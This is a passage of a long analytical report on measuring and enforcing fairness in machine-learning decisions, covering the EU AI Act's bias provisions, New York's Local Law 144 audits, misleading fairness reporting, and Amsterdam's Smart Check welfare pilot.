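| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the data |
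| No transfer to other parties, or access by them | Sharing raw data with an outside partner, as Airbnb does, looks difficult |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Checking later whether the gap has reopened may require new data |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | Explain why other data would not have worked |

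Secure computation might satisfy the ban on access by others, since the other party sees only encrypted data, but this isn't stated in the text. LinkedIn's arrangement, with both teams inside one company, would probably satisfy the ban more easily. Guessing someone's ethnicity from their surname isn't a reliable way to avoid the rules, because inferred data can also count as sensitive.

Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that build or use other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit model can now test it on its own customers' data, if the processing is strictly necessary to address a bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The European Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", but the Council and Parliament raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital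 Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January keeping the "strictly necessary" standard.

Under the new article, organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that build or use other AI systems, may test for bias but do not have to. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias and correct it, but the same regulation postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The permission already applies, so providers can prepare in the meantime. The rules may also change again, because a separate proposal on data and privacy law was still under negotiation in early July, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

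### Whether to collect the data at all

People who favour collecting group data argue that an organisation can't fix a gap it doesn't know about, and that discrimination continues whether or not anyone measures it. The lender in the two neighbourhoods could honestly say that it never considers race, and rejected applicants would have no figures to challenge it with. EU legislators accepted this argument when they called bias detection a substantial public interest.

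Others reply that a list of people by ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation is itself dangerous, because thieves can steal it, a new owner can use it for advertising, and a hostile government can demand it. Osoba and colleagues, who favour measurement, concede that these harms fall hardest on the people measurement is meant to protect, and that the risk grows the more data a company holds and the longer it keeps it.

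For large groups, a company can reduce this conflict by asking only a random sample of its customers which group they belong to. To measure a gap in selection rates to within five percentage points, it needs about 770 people from each group. If the smaller group makes up 5 percent of its customers, a sample of about 15,000 would be enough, even if the company has millions. The company could delete the answers after calculating the gap. Getting people to answer is difficult, though, and a sample of volunteers can mislead, as LinkedIn found.

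Gaps are harder to measure for very small groups, because the noise needed to protect their members can hide the gap. If a lender has 12 applicants from a persecuted minority, none of these methods can measure that group's gap both safely and accurately. The lender would probably learn more by reviewing those 12 decisions individually, or by asking organisations that represent the minority what happens when its members apply for loans.

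## Whether fairness metrics make developers answerable

A company that measures a group gap doesn't have to show anyone the result. A lender could run every metric in a toolkit, learn that it turns away creditworthy people from one group, and keep the figures to itself. Accountability has five parts that an outsider can check:

| Part | What to look for | What a fairness metric contributes |
|---|---|---|
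| Responsible party | A named person or organisation that must answer for the model | Nothing, unless that party has promised to keep a gap below a limit |
| Record of choices | Dated notes on the data, metrics and models the developer considered | One entry, the size of the gap |
| Reasons | An explanation that a rejected applicant can use | Very little, because it describes groups and not individuals |
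| Route for challenge | Someone with the power to review and change a decision | Evidence that a whole group is doing worse |
| Outside verification | An independent person who can recalculate the figures | A precise figure to recalculate |

No accepted score combines these parts, and it is hard to see how one could, because strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. A firm with excellent records but no responsible party would score four out of five, yet nobody would have to answer for what the records show.

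A developer can also be accountable to one party but not to another. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, treat accountability as a relationship in which one party owes explanations to another that can judge it and perhaps punish it. A bank might open its model to a regulator and tell rejected applicants nothing, in which case it would be accountable to the regulator but not to the applicants.

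### Many contributors, nobody responsible

Suppose a bank's model declines too many creditworthy people in group B. Branch staff recorded the past repayments, a contractor cleaned the data, a vendor trained the model with a technology company's free library, and a manager at the bank set the threshold. Each can blame somebody else. Cooper and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and think shared toolkits make it worse because the people who write general-purpose software don't know how others will use it. Cooper and colleagues consider it possible to trace the harm to its source, but a rejected applicant can't do so.

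They describe three more barriers. Developers can present errors as unavoidable because every statistical model makes some. Vendors can refuse audits by claiming trade secrecy while disclaiming liability in their terms of service. People can also blame the computer, and a fairness metric can make this easier. If a company promises a gap below 0.05 and achieves it, it may treat any remaining harm as a property of the model, even though a person chose that limit.

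Cooper and colleagues cite the company behind COMPAS, which blamed the incompatibility of fairness metrics and pointed to one that its score satisfied. Chouldechova proved that the incompatibility is real, but it doesn't explain why the score should satisfy that metric instead of another. Cooper and colleagues also note that when affected people help design a model, others can shift the blame to them. A company that lets stakeholders set the weights on different metrics should therefore still be responsible for the result.

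One proposed remedy is strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody proves it was at fault. If that party were a bank, the applicants it declined would not have to work out which contributor made the mistake. Another is to audit each stage of development instead of only the finished model.

This requires records. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) proposes five documents for every dataset: a statement of requirements, a design document, a diary of how the team carried out the design, a testing report and a maintenance plan. Each has named roles, including an owner for the design and, in the maintenance plan, a "data contester" who can dispute the data. The bank's design document would show who decided that past repayments were a good enough measure of creditworthiness, and what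 they assumed about the people the bank had declined. Hutchinson and colleagues consider such practices necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

### Whether fairness makes decisions harder to explain

Naming a responsible person or keeping a diary doesn't widen the gap between groups, so any conflict between fairness and accountability is most likely to be over giving reasons for decisions. A bank that decides borderline cases at random could at least tell the applicant so and keep a record of the draw for an auditor. Separate thresholds for each group are easy to explain, but a bank may not want to explain them if they are illegal.

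A more general argument is that a model simple enough for people to understand will be less fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, make this argument about a college that ranks its applicants:

1. Once the college knows everything relevant about an applicant, group membership makes no difference to how well they would do.
2. Fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the strongest applications, perhaps because they went to schools with less money.
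3. A simple model ignores some features, so it puts different applicants in the same category and gives them all the category's average score.
4. It is always possible to find a category containing either disadvantaged applicants who are better than its average or advantaged applicants who are worse.
5. Ranking those applicants separately improves the quality of the intake and increases the disadvantaged group's share of places.

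Suppose 100 applicants have high grades, 60 of them advantaged and 40 disadvantaged. Forty of the advantaged and 20 of the disadvantaged also wrote strong essays. Of these 100, those with strong essays would score 90 in their final exams and those with weak essays would score 60. Everyone else has low grades and would do worse. The college has 60 places.

| Admission rule | Average exam score | Disadvantaged students admitted |
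|---|---|---|
| Lottery among applicants with high grades | 78 | 24 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays, then a lottery for the other places | 80 | 30 |
| Advantaged applicants with high grades | 80 | 0 |
| High grades and strong essays, whatever the group | 90 | 20 |

The second rule beats the simple lottery on both measures, in line with the theorem. The third rule illustrates the other result, that simplicity gives the college a reason to discriminate. If the college can't see essays, it does better by preferring advantaged applicants, who average 80, compared with 75 for disadvantaged applicants with the same grades. Knowing an applicant's group gains it nothing once it reads the essays.

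The last rule shows a limit of the theorem. Reading everyone's essay gives the best exam results but admits fewer disadvantaged students than the lottery. Some more complex rule always beats the simple one on both measures, but it may not be the most accurate rule. In this example, the rule that is better on both measures openly favours one group, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that no such restriction applies to many disadvantaged groups, such as people from a particular area. Their definition of simplicity covers dropping features and using short decision trees, but not every way of making a model understandable.

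The theorem also assumes that the college knows how well each kind of applicant would do, whereas real developers have to estimate this from limited data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) predicted six types of reoffending over two periods, using data from Florida and Kentucky. Models too complicated to understand were not significantly more accurate than interpretable ones on any of the 12 problems, and some of the interpretable models fit in a table on one page. The interpretable models were also generally more accurate than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a score that several US states use.

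Wang and colleagues tested two interpretable models for fairness in Kentucky. Both were approximately calibrated for black and white defendants and for men and women, while the Arnold score was not calibrated at its higher values. This shows that a simple model can meet a fairness standard. But they compared the two models only with the Arnold score, not with the complicated models, so the comparison doesn't test whether simplicity made them less fair. They also found that fairness and interpretability conflict in practice, because most existing techniques for enforcing fairness transform the data or the model in ways that people can't interpret.

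*Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022) found that, on data from Georgia, the most accurate models were complicated and none of them did comparatively well on fairness. One simple model, a form of regression that drops weak features, was more accurate than a neural network. A developer therefore can't assume that an understandable model will be less fair. The sensible check is to train a complicated model too and see whether the features the simple one dropped would have helped the disadvantaged group.

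### How an accurate figure can mislead

A company can publish a misleading fairness report in which every number is correct. The first invented lender fails three of Aequitas's five tests. If it picks its metrics after seeing the results, it can publish only the two tests it passes.

A firm can also pick the data split or the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Suppose a model passes the four-fifths test on 10 percent of possible test samples. A firm that tries 20 independent samples has an 88 percent chance of at least one pass, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ is 0.88. Retraining the model gives the firm more chances to pass. Cooper and colleagues point out that changing just the order of the training records can noticeably change how well a tumour-detection model works.

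Explanations can mislead too. When a model is too complicated to understand, a company may explain it with a simpler one that imitates its decisions. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed that software can search for an imitation that closely matches the original but looks fairer. Suppose the lender, which approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, publishes an imitation that approves 50 and 40. The two can agree on 180 of the 200 decisions, yet the selection ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Ten people in group B whom the lender declined appear in the explanation as approvals.

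Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, warn that explanation tools can also mislead developers themselves into thinking a model is unbiased. The remedy in both cases is to calculate the metrics on the model's real decisions. If a company publishes an imitation, it should report how often the imitation's decisions differ from the model's in each group.

Three safeguards deal with most of the other problems. Before seeing any results, the developer tells an outside party which metric, limit, groups and number of runs it will use. It then reports every run, giving the range as well as the average. Somebody independent also tests the model on data the developer has never had. This last safeguard matters most, because a developer can follow its plan exactly and still use data that don't resemble its customers. A record of the rejected models would also show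 whether the developer had passed over a less discriminatory one.

### What happened in New York

New York City has required a fairness metric since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results by race and sex, and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure is a selection ratio like the one in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply.

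For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool's score outweighs every other factor, is the only factor or overrules people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders can't tell a company that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

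Employers also had reasons not to publish. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a published audit can help someone bring a discrimination case that could cost the employer much more. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The effect on applicants depends on how fairly people screened them instead.

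For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues then collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier sample, in which 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. If each of 20 ratios has an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56 percent.

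Many of the audits had more basic faults:

- Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and in several cases for far more applicants than it was known. Where the audit gave the number missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share would be 28 percent.
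- About 16 percent of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor generated the scores at random, and another's data gave every group the same selection rate.
- Employers may pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or nothing about its own applicants.

The metric can also fail to measure the decision that matters. For tools that give scores, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The ratio is 1, so the groups are equal on this metric. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, women's selection rate is a ninth of men's, but the audit won't show that disparity.

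Local Law 144 also does little for the other parts of accountability. It puts the duties on employers, although the vendors usually hold the model and its training data. It gives applicants no right to sue, and employers don't have to offer an alternative to the tool unless another law requires one. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that even the verification is loosely defined, because auditors decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

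The city's enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their tools. Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations and the city found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

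The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is not neutral, since it produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described an enforcement agency that had more money and staff and was interested in algorithmic decisions. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires the city to study how such tools affect employees.

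New York's experience shows that requiring employers to publish a metric achieves little if they decide whether the requirement applies to them and nobody checks. It is weaker evidence about what a better law could do. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format and a rule against overwriting old audits, which would make the figures easier to check.

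### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will go further than New York's law by requiring providers of high-risk systems to correct bias as well as look for it. This requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the Act for naming no fairness metric. Requiring a single metric would be a poor solution, because the right metric depends on the decision. But without any guidance, a provider can choose the metric that makes its system look best.

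Technical standards could provide that guidance, and a provider that follows the official ones will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason for the postponement, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, when the timeline was last updated, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the Act are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

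### Proving a metric without revealing the model

Companies often resist outside verification because they want to keep their models secret. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could remove that objection. For a lender, it could work like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of digital seal that hides the model but makes it practically impossible to swap it for another later.
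2. An auditor chooses the test data, the metric and the limit.
3. The lender runs the model on the data and produces a proof that the sealed model meets the limit, for example that the selection ratio is at least 0.80.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model's parameters.
5. When the lender later decides on a real application, it can prove that the decision came from the same sealed model.

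The lender must seal the model before seeing the test data, because otherwise it could tune the model to pass. The model's parameters stay secret, and in some versions the test data and individual decisions do too. The auditor usually learns the model's type and size, and whether it met the limit.

The main drawback is the computing power required, because the proof has to cover every calculation the model makes on every test record. With 10,000 records, a simple formula with 50 features needs 500,000 multiplications, while a neural network that uses each of its 10 million parameters once per record needs 100 billion. Proving a calculation takes much more work than doing it, so a proof that is practical for a credit-scoring formula may take too much computing power for a large network.

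Random checks can reduce the work of proving real decisions. The lender commits to all its decisions, then proves only those an auditor picks at random. If the lender had altered 1 percent of the decisions, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

Such a proof would prevent some of the tricks described above. A lender could not substitute a fairer-looking imitation, because the proof concerns the sealed model. But the proof's value depends on the data and the metric. An auditor who used random scores, as one did in New York, would get a valid proof, but only about those scores. The proof also would not account for biased labels, unrepresentative applicants or staff who overrule the model. An applicant could be sure that the lender used the sealed model, but she still would not know why the model rejected her or who could change the decision.

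## At which stage of development a diagnosis changes the model

By the time an auditor checks a finished model, its developers have already chosen what to predict, which records to learn from and which errors to tolerate. An earlier diagnosis can change those choices, but its figures are only estimates because the final model hasn't been built yet.

| Stage | What the team can measure | Decision it informs | What it can't reveal |
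|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Errors of the current process, by group | Whether to build a model, which metric to use, how large a gap to accept | How any model will behave |
| Data | Group sizes, base rates, missing values, agreement between people who label the same case | Whether to collect more data, relabel cases or predict something else | Which errors the real model will make |
| Training | Accuracy and group gaps of each candidate model | Features, mitigation method, threshold | Errors in the labels |
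| Validation | Gaps on recent cases, with no consequences for anyone | Whether to start a pilot | How staff and applicants will react |
| Pilot | Decisions and outcomes in real use | Whether to continue, change or stop | Later effects, and missed cases unless staff also check some that the model passed |

Amsterdam took a model for checking welfare applications through all five stages, and gave journalists enough data to see which diagnoses changed it.

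### A requirement that a model can fail

*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines fairness requirements as explicit, verifiable, context-specific statements of how a system should treat people equitably. Many requirements in practice are much vaguer. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) cites a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". No test result could show that a model had broken this rule, and taken literally, it might even stop the lender from considering income.

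For a model that picks welfare applications for investigation, a testable requirement could look like this, where a "sound" application is one that doesn't warrant investigation:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Metric | False positive rate, the share of sound applications that the model flags |
| Groups | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants; women and men |
| Tolerance | At most 10 percent in any group, and a gap of at most 5 percentage points, including the margin of error |
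| Data | Six months of recent applications that played no part in training, which investigators review on paper without seeing the model's score |
| Owner | The head of the welfare department, who must stop the model if it fails |

The 10 percent limit prevents levelling down. Including the margin of error gives the city a reason to collect enough data. With 1,500 sound applications in each group and about 10 percent of them flagged, the margin is about 2 points, so the measured gap would have to be below 3 points.

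ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 12791 its treatment in classification and regression, ISO/IEC 5338 the life cycle of an AI system, and IEEE 7003 algorithmic bias. These standards help a team organise and document its checks, but they don't set a largest acceptable gap, so the owner still has to choose and defend one.

Requirements get less attention than later stages. Nguyen and colleagues sorted passages from 65 reports, blog posts and other documents from outside academic publishing, and found 55 on training and mitigation and 31 on monitoring, but 14 on requirements and policy. These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from what works.

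### Checks before training

The easiest checks don't require a model. A team can count the people in each group, compare the groups' base rates and ask two people to label the same cases separately.

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, present a tool that goes further. It is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and starts when a developer right-clicks on a data file:

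1. The developer picks the outcome and the protected attributes.
2. The tool trains a small neural network on the data, as a stand-in for the real model.
3. It takes one person's record, changes only the protected attributes and notes how the prediction changes.
4. It searches for the people whose scores on this test are highest, and for the features and parts of the network that contribute most.

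The first run takes about a minute and a half, and later runs take 12 seconds. The check therefore comes before the real model's training, though it does involve training a model. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari tried it on three familiar datasets:

| | Adult | German Credit | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the tool counts as discriminated against | 96.0% | 100.0% | 51.6% |
| Lowest predicted probability divided by highest, average per person | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
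| People for whom this ratio breaks the four-fifths rule | 69.8% | 3.5% | 42.2% |
| Accuracy of the stand-in | 84.1% | 68.5% | 88.3% |

The first row is misleading. As the paper defines the measure behind it, the tool averages a person's predicted probability, *p*, over all versions of the record and calculates the entropy:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Anyone who scores above 0.1 bits counts as discriminated against. But if the network gives someone a 65 percent probability whatever their age or sex, the score is 0.93 bits, even though these protected attributes have no effect. A score below 0.1 requires a confidence level of almost 99 percent. The measure therefore conflates discrimination with uncertainty, which probably explains why the average score on German Credit was 0.935 bits although changing age and sex barely altered the predictions.

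The ratio of lowest to highest probability is more useful, because it does depend on the protected attributes. A developer who got the Adult result would have good reason to investigate further before choosing a model. But a good result wouldn't show that the data is fair. The ratio covers only the direct effect of attributes included in the stand-in's inputs, and a real model without those attributes could still discriminate through other features. The stand-in also learns from the recorded outcomes, so it can't detect errors in them. On the bank data, the gaps between groups were close to zero simply because the stand-in predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

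### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam started designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted the model to send fewer people to the investigators and find more of the applications with errors.

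In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

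The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each feature adds to a score. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality or gender. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The city chose the false positive share as its fairness metric, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric was mainly about efficiency.

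The developers then ran a shadow test. They applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated these figures for the first model from data the city supplied:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of applicants flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
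| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (share of sound applications flagged) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three metrics, and Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of sound applications, which was 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch ones. The base rates of unsound applications were therefore 47 and 60 percent.

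Because of this difference, the city's metric can show perfect parity even when non-Dutch people with sound applications are more likely to face investigation. If the developers had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to exactly 13.70 percent, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 13.70 / 0.40, or 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. The false positive share does have a practical advantage, because investigators can measure it by checking only the applications that the model flags.

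The gap was wider between Western and non-Western nationals, with non-Western nationals almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The city also found a different pattern among its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. In the standard version of this method, a case's weight is the overall share of cases with its label, divided by the share in its own group. If 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western ones warranted investigation, the weights would be:

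| | Warranted investigation | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 |

Each group then has a weighted base rate of 50 percent. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions, and the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did a gap the city had not checked, between parents and people without children.

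Lighthouse Reports concludes that narrowing one gap always widens another when base rates differ. This happened in Amsterdam, but it isn't a mathematical law. Suppose the city had ignored a random eighth of the first model's flags for non-Dutch applicants:

| Gap, Dutch to non-Dutch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 11.8 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
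| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 12.5 points |

Three gaps shrink and none grows. This would be a poor policy, since it also ignores correct flags, but it disproves the claim.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

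The gaps reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, though it had been 20 percent more accurate in earlier internal tests.

Some of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

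Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and better than staff at choosing what to investigate.

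### Why the gaps reversed

Nobody has established the cause. There are several candidates, and the city could have tested most of them with the model it had:

| Possible cause | Why it is plausible | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective labels | The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation | Have two investigators judge the same applications separately |
| Unrepresentative training data | Over half of the training cases were positive, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people | Compare the model's errors on a random sample of applications |
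| Threshold too low | The pilot flagged too many people | Recalculate the gaps at higher thresholds |
| Changed population | The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones | Run the first model on the pilot applications too |

The training data and the threshold together could explain the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases warranted investigation, compared with 7 percent of real applications, and the two sets differ in no other way. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Among real applications, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9 percent. To flag only applications with at least a 56 percent chance of warranting investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

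This calculation is rough because 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share that warranted investigation. But anyone could have compared the two percentages before training began.

Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have corrected the number of flags, but finds the reversed gaps harder to explain. The two problems may be connected, because if the groups' scores have different distributions, moving the threshold changes each group's errors by a different amount.

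Running the first model on the pilot applications would help to separate the effect of reweighting from other causes. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants in 2023, reweighting can't be the whole explanation. Investigators would have to review the applications that only the first model flagged to find out whether those flags were right. The pilot's pattern also resembled the caseworkers' pattern, which weakly suggests a cause that the two processes shared, such as the mix of applicants or the way staff judged the flags.

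Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot wrongly flagged 14 percent of 800 men and 17 percent of 800 women, the 3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The pilot's design makes the causes harder to separate. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If the city had assigned applications at random to the model or to a caseworker, it could have seen whether caseworkers produced the same gaps in the same months.

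Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no technical change would have been enough. He warned that reweighting by nationality might leave bias against migrant women, for example. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. That question concerns the project's requirements, so it could not have been settled by testing Smart Check.

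### How developers use toolkits

Amsterdam's team knew about fairness metrics and had time to use them, but many developers lack both the knowledge and the time. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners use Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. They asked the practitioners to think aloud while building a model that would help a school decide which students needed tutoring.

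Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, without considering whether other features might act as proxies for them. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive features would mean.

The toolkits also influenced what the models predicted. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. They changed the model's requirements to suit a tool meant for diagnosis. This can matter a great deal for tutoring, because if the pass mark is 10, a student heading for a 9 and one heading for a 2 both count as failing, though the second probably needs much more help.

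The sessions were short, so participants may have hurried more than they would at work. But in a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem in their own jobs. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. They recruited people without mentioning fairness, which should have made the sample less biased towards enthusiasts. Their paper gives two sets of counts for how participants checked whether a model was fair:

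| How participants checked fairness | Main results | Table of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit fairness metrics | 3 | 2 |
| Little or no evaluation | 12 | 8 |
| General performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 | 16 |

The two versions give different counts of the participants who did almost nothing and those who relied on accuracy. Both support the main finding that no more than 3 of the 26 used a real fairness metric. One participant thought a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80 percent.

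Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable, and four as a core value. A data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless it was explicitly a product requirement. Such teams may benefit more from a written fairness requirement, with someone responsible for it, than from another metric.

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 people who worked in software about what leads them to use fairness toolkits. The intention to use a toolkit was most closely linked to the belief that it would help with the job, followed by habit. Actual use was most closely linked to habit. Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and support from the organisation had no significant effect.

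The result for habit is less informative than it looks, because people who use a tool often will naturally say it has become a habit. Difficulty may put people off a toolkit at the start and matter less once they have learned it, which could explain why the result for ease of use seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' interviews, in which 10 of 11 participants said a toolkit must fit easily into their existing work. Those participants were new to the toolkits, while Voria and colleagues deliberately recruited people who already knew about them.

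Toolkits also have to last as long as the models they check. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, only 32 percent of them actively maintained as of 2024. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53 percent of such projects became inactive within three years. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations had the steadiest activity. A city that expects to use a model for ten years should therefore keep the four counts for each group, so that it can calculate the metrics without any particular toolkit.

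### Early or late

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari write that bias is cheaper to fix when developers find it early. This is plausible, but their experiments measured the tool's results and speed on three datasets, not the cost of fixing bias. The evidence about developers' habits comes from interviews, surveys and one set of observed sessions. It shows that many teams don't measure fairness at all, but not that measuring it earlier would have improved their models.

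In Amsterdam, which is only a single case, the council's objections changed the features, the shadow test led to the reweighting, and the pilot ended the project. Only a test on new applications could have revealed the reversed gaps, but the city could have spotted the mismatch between its training data and real applications before training the model. The council had also questioned the whole idea more than a year before the pilot.

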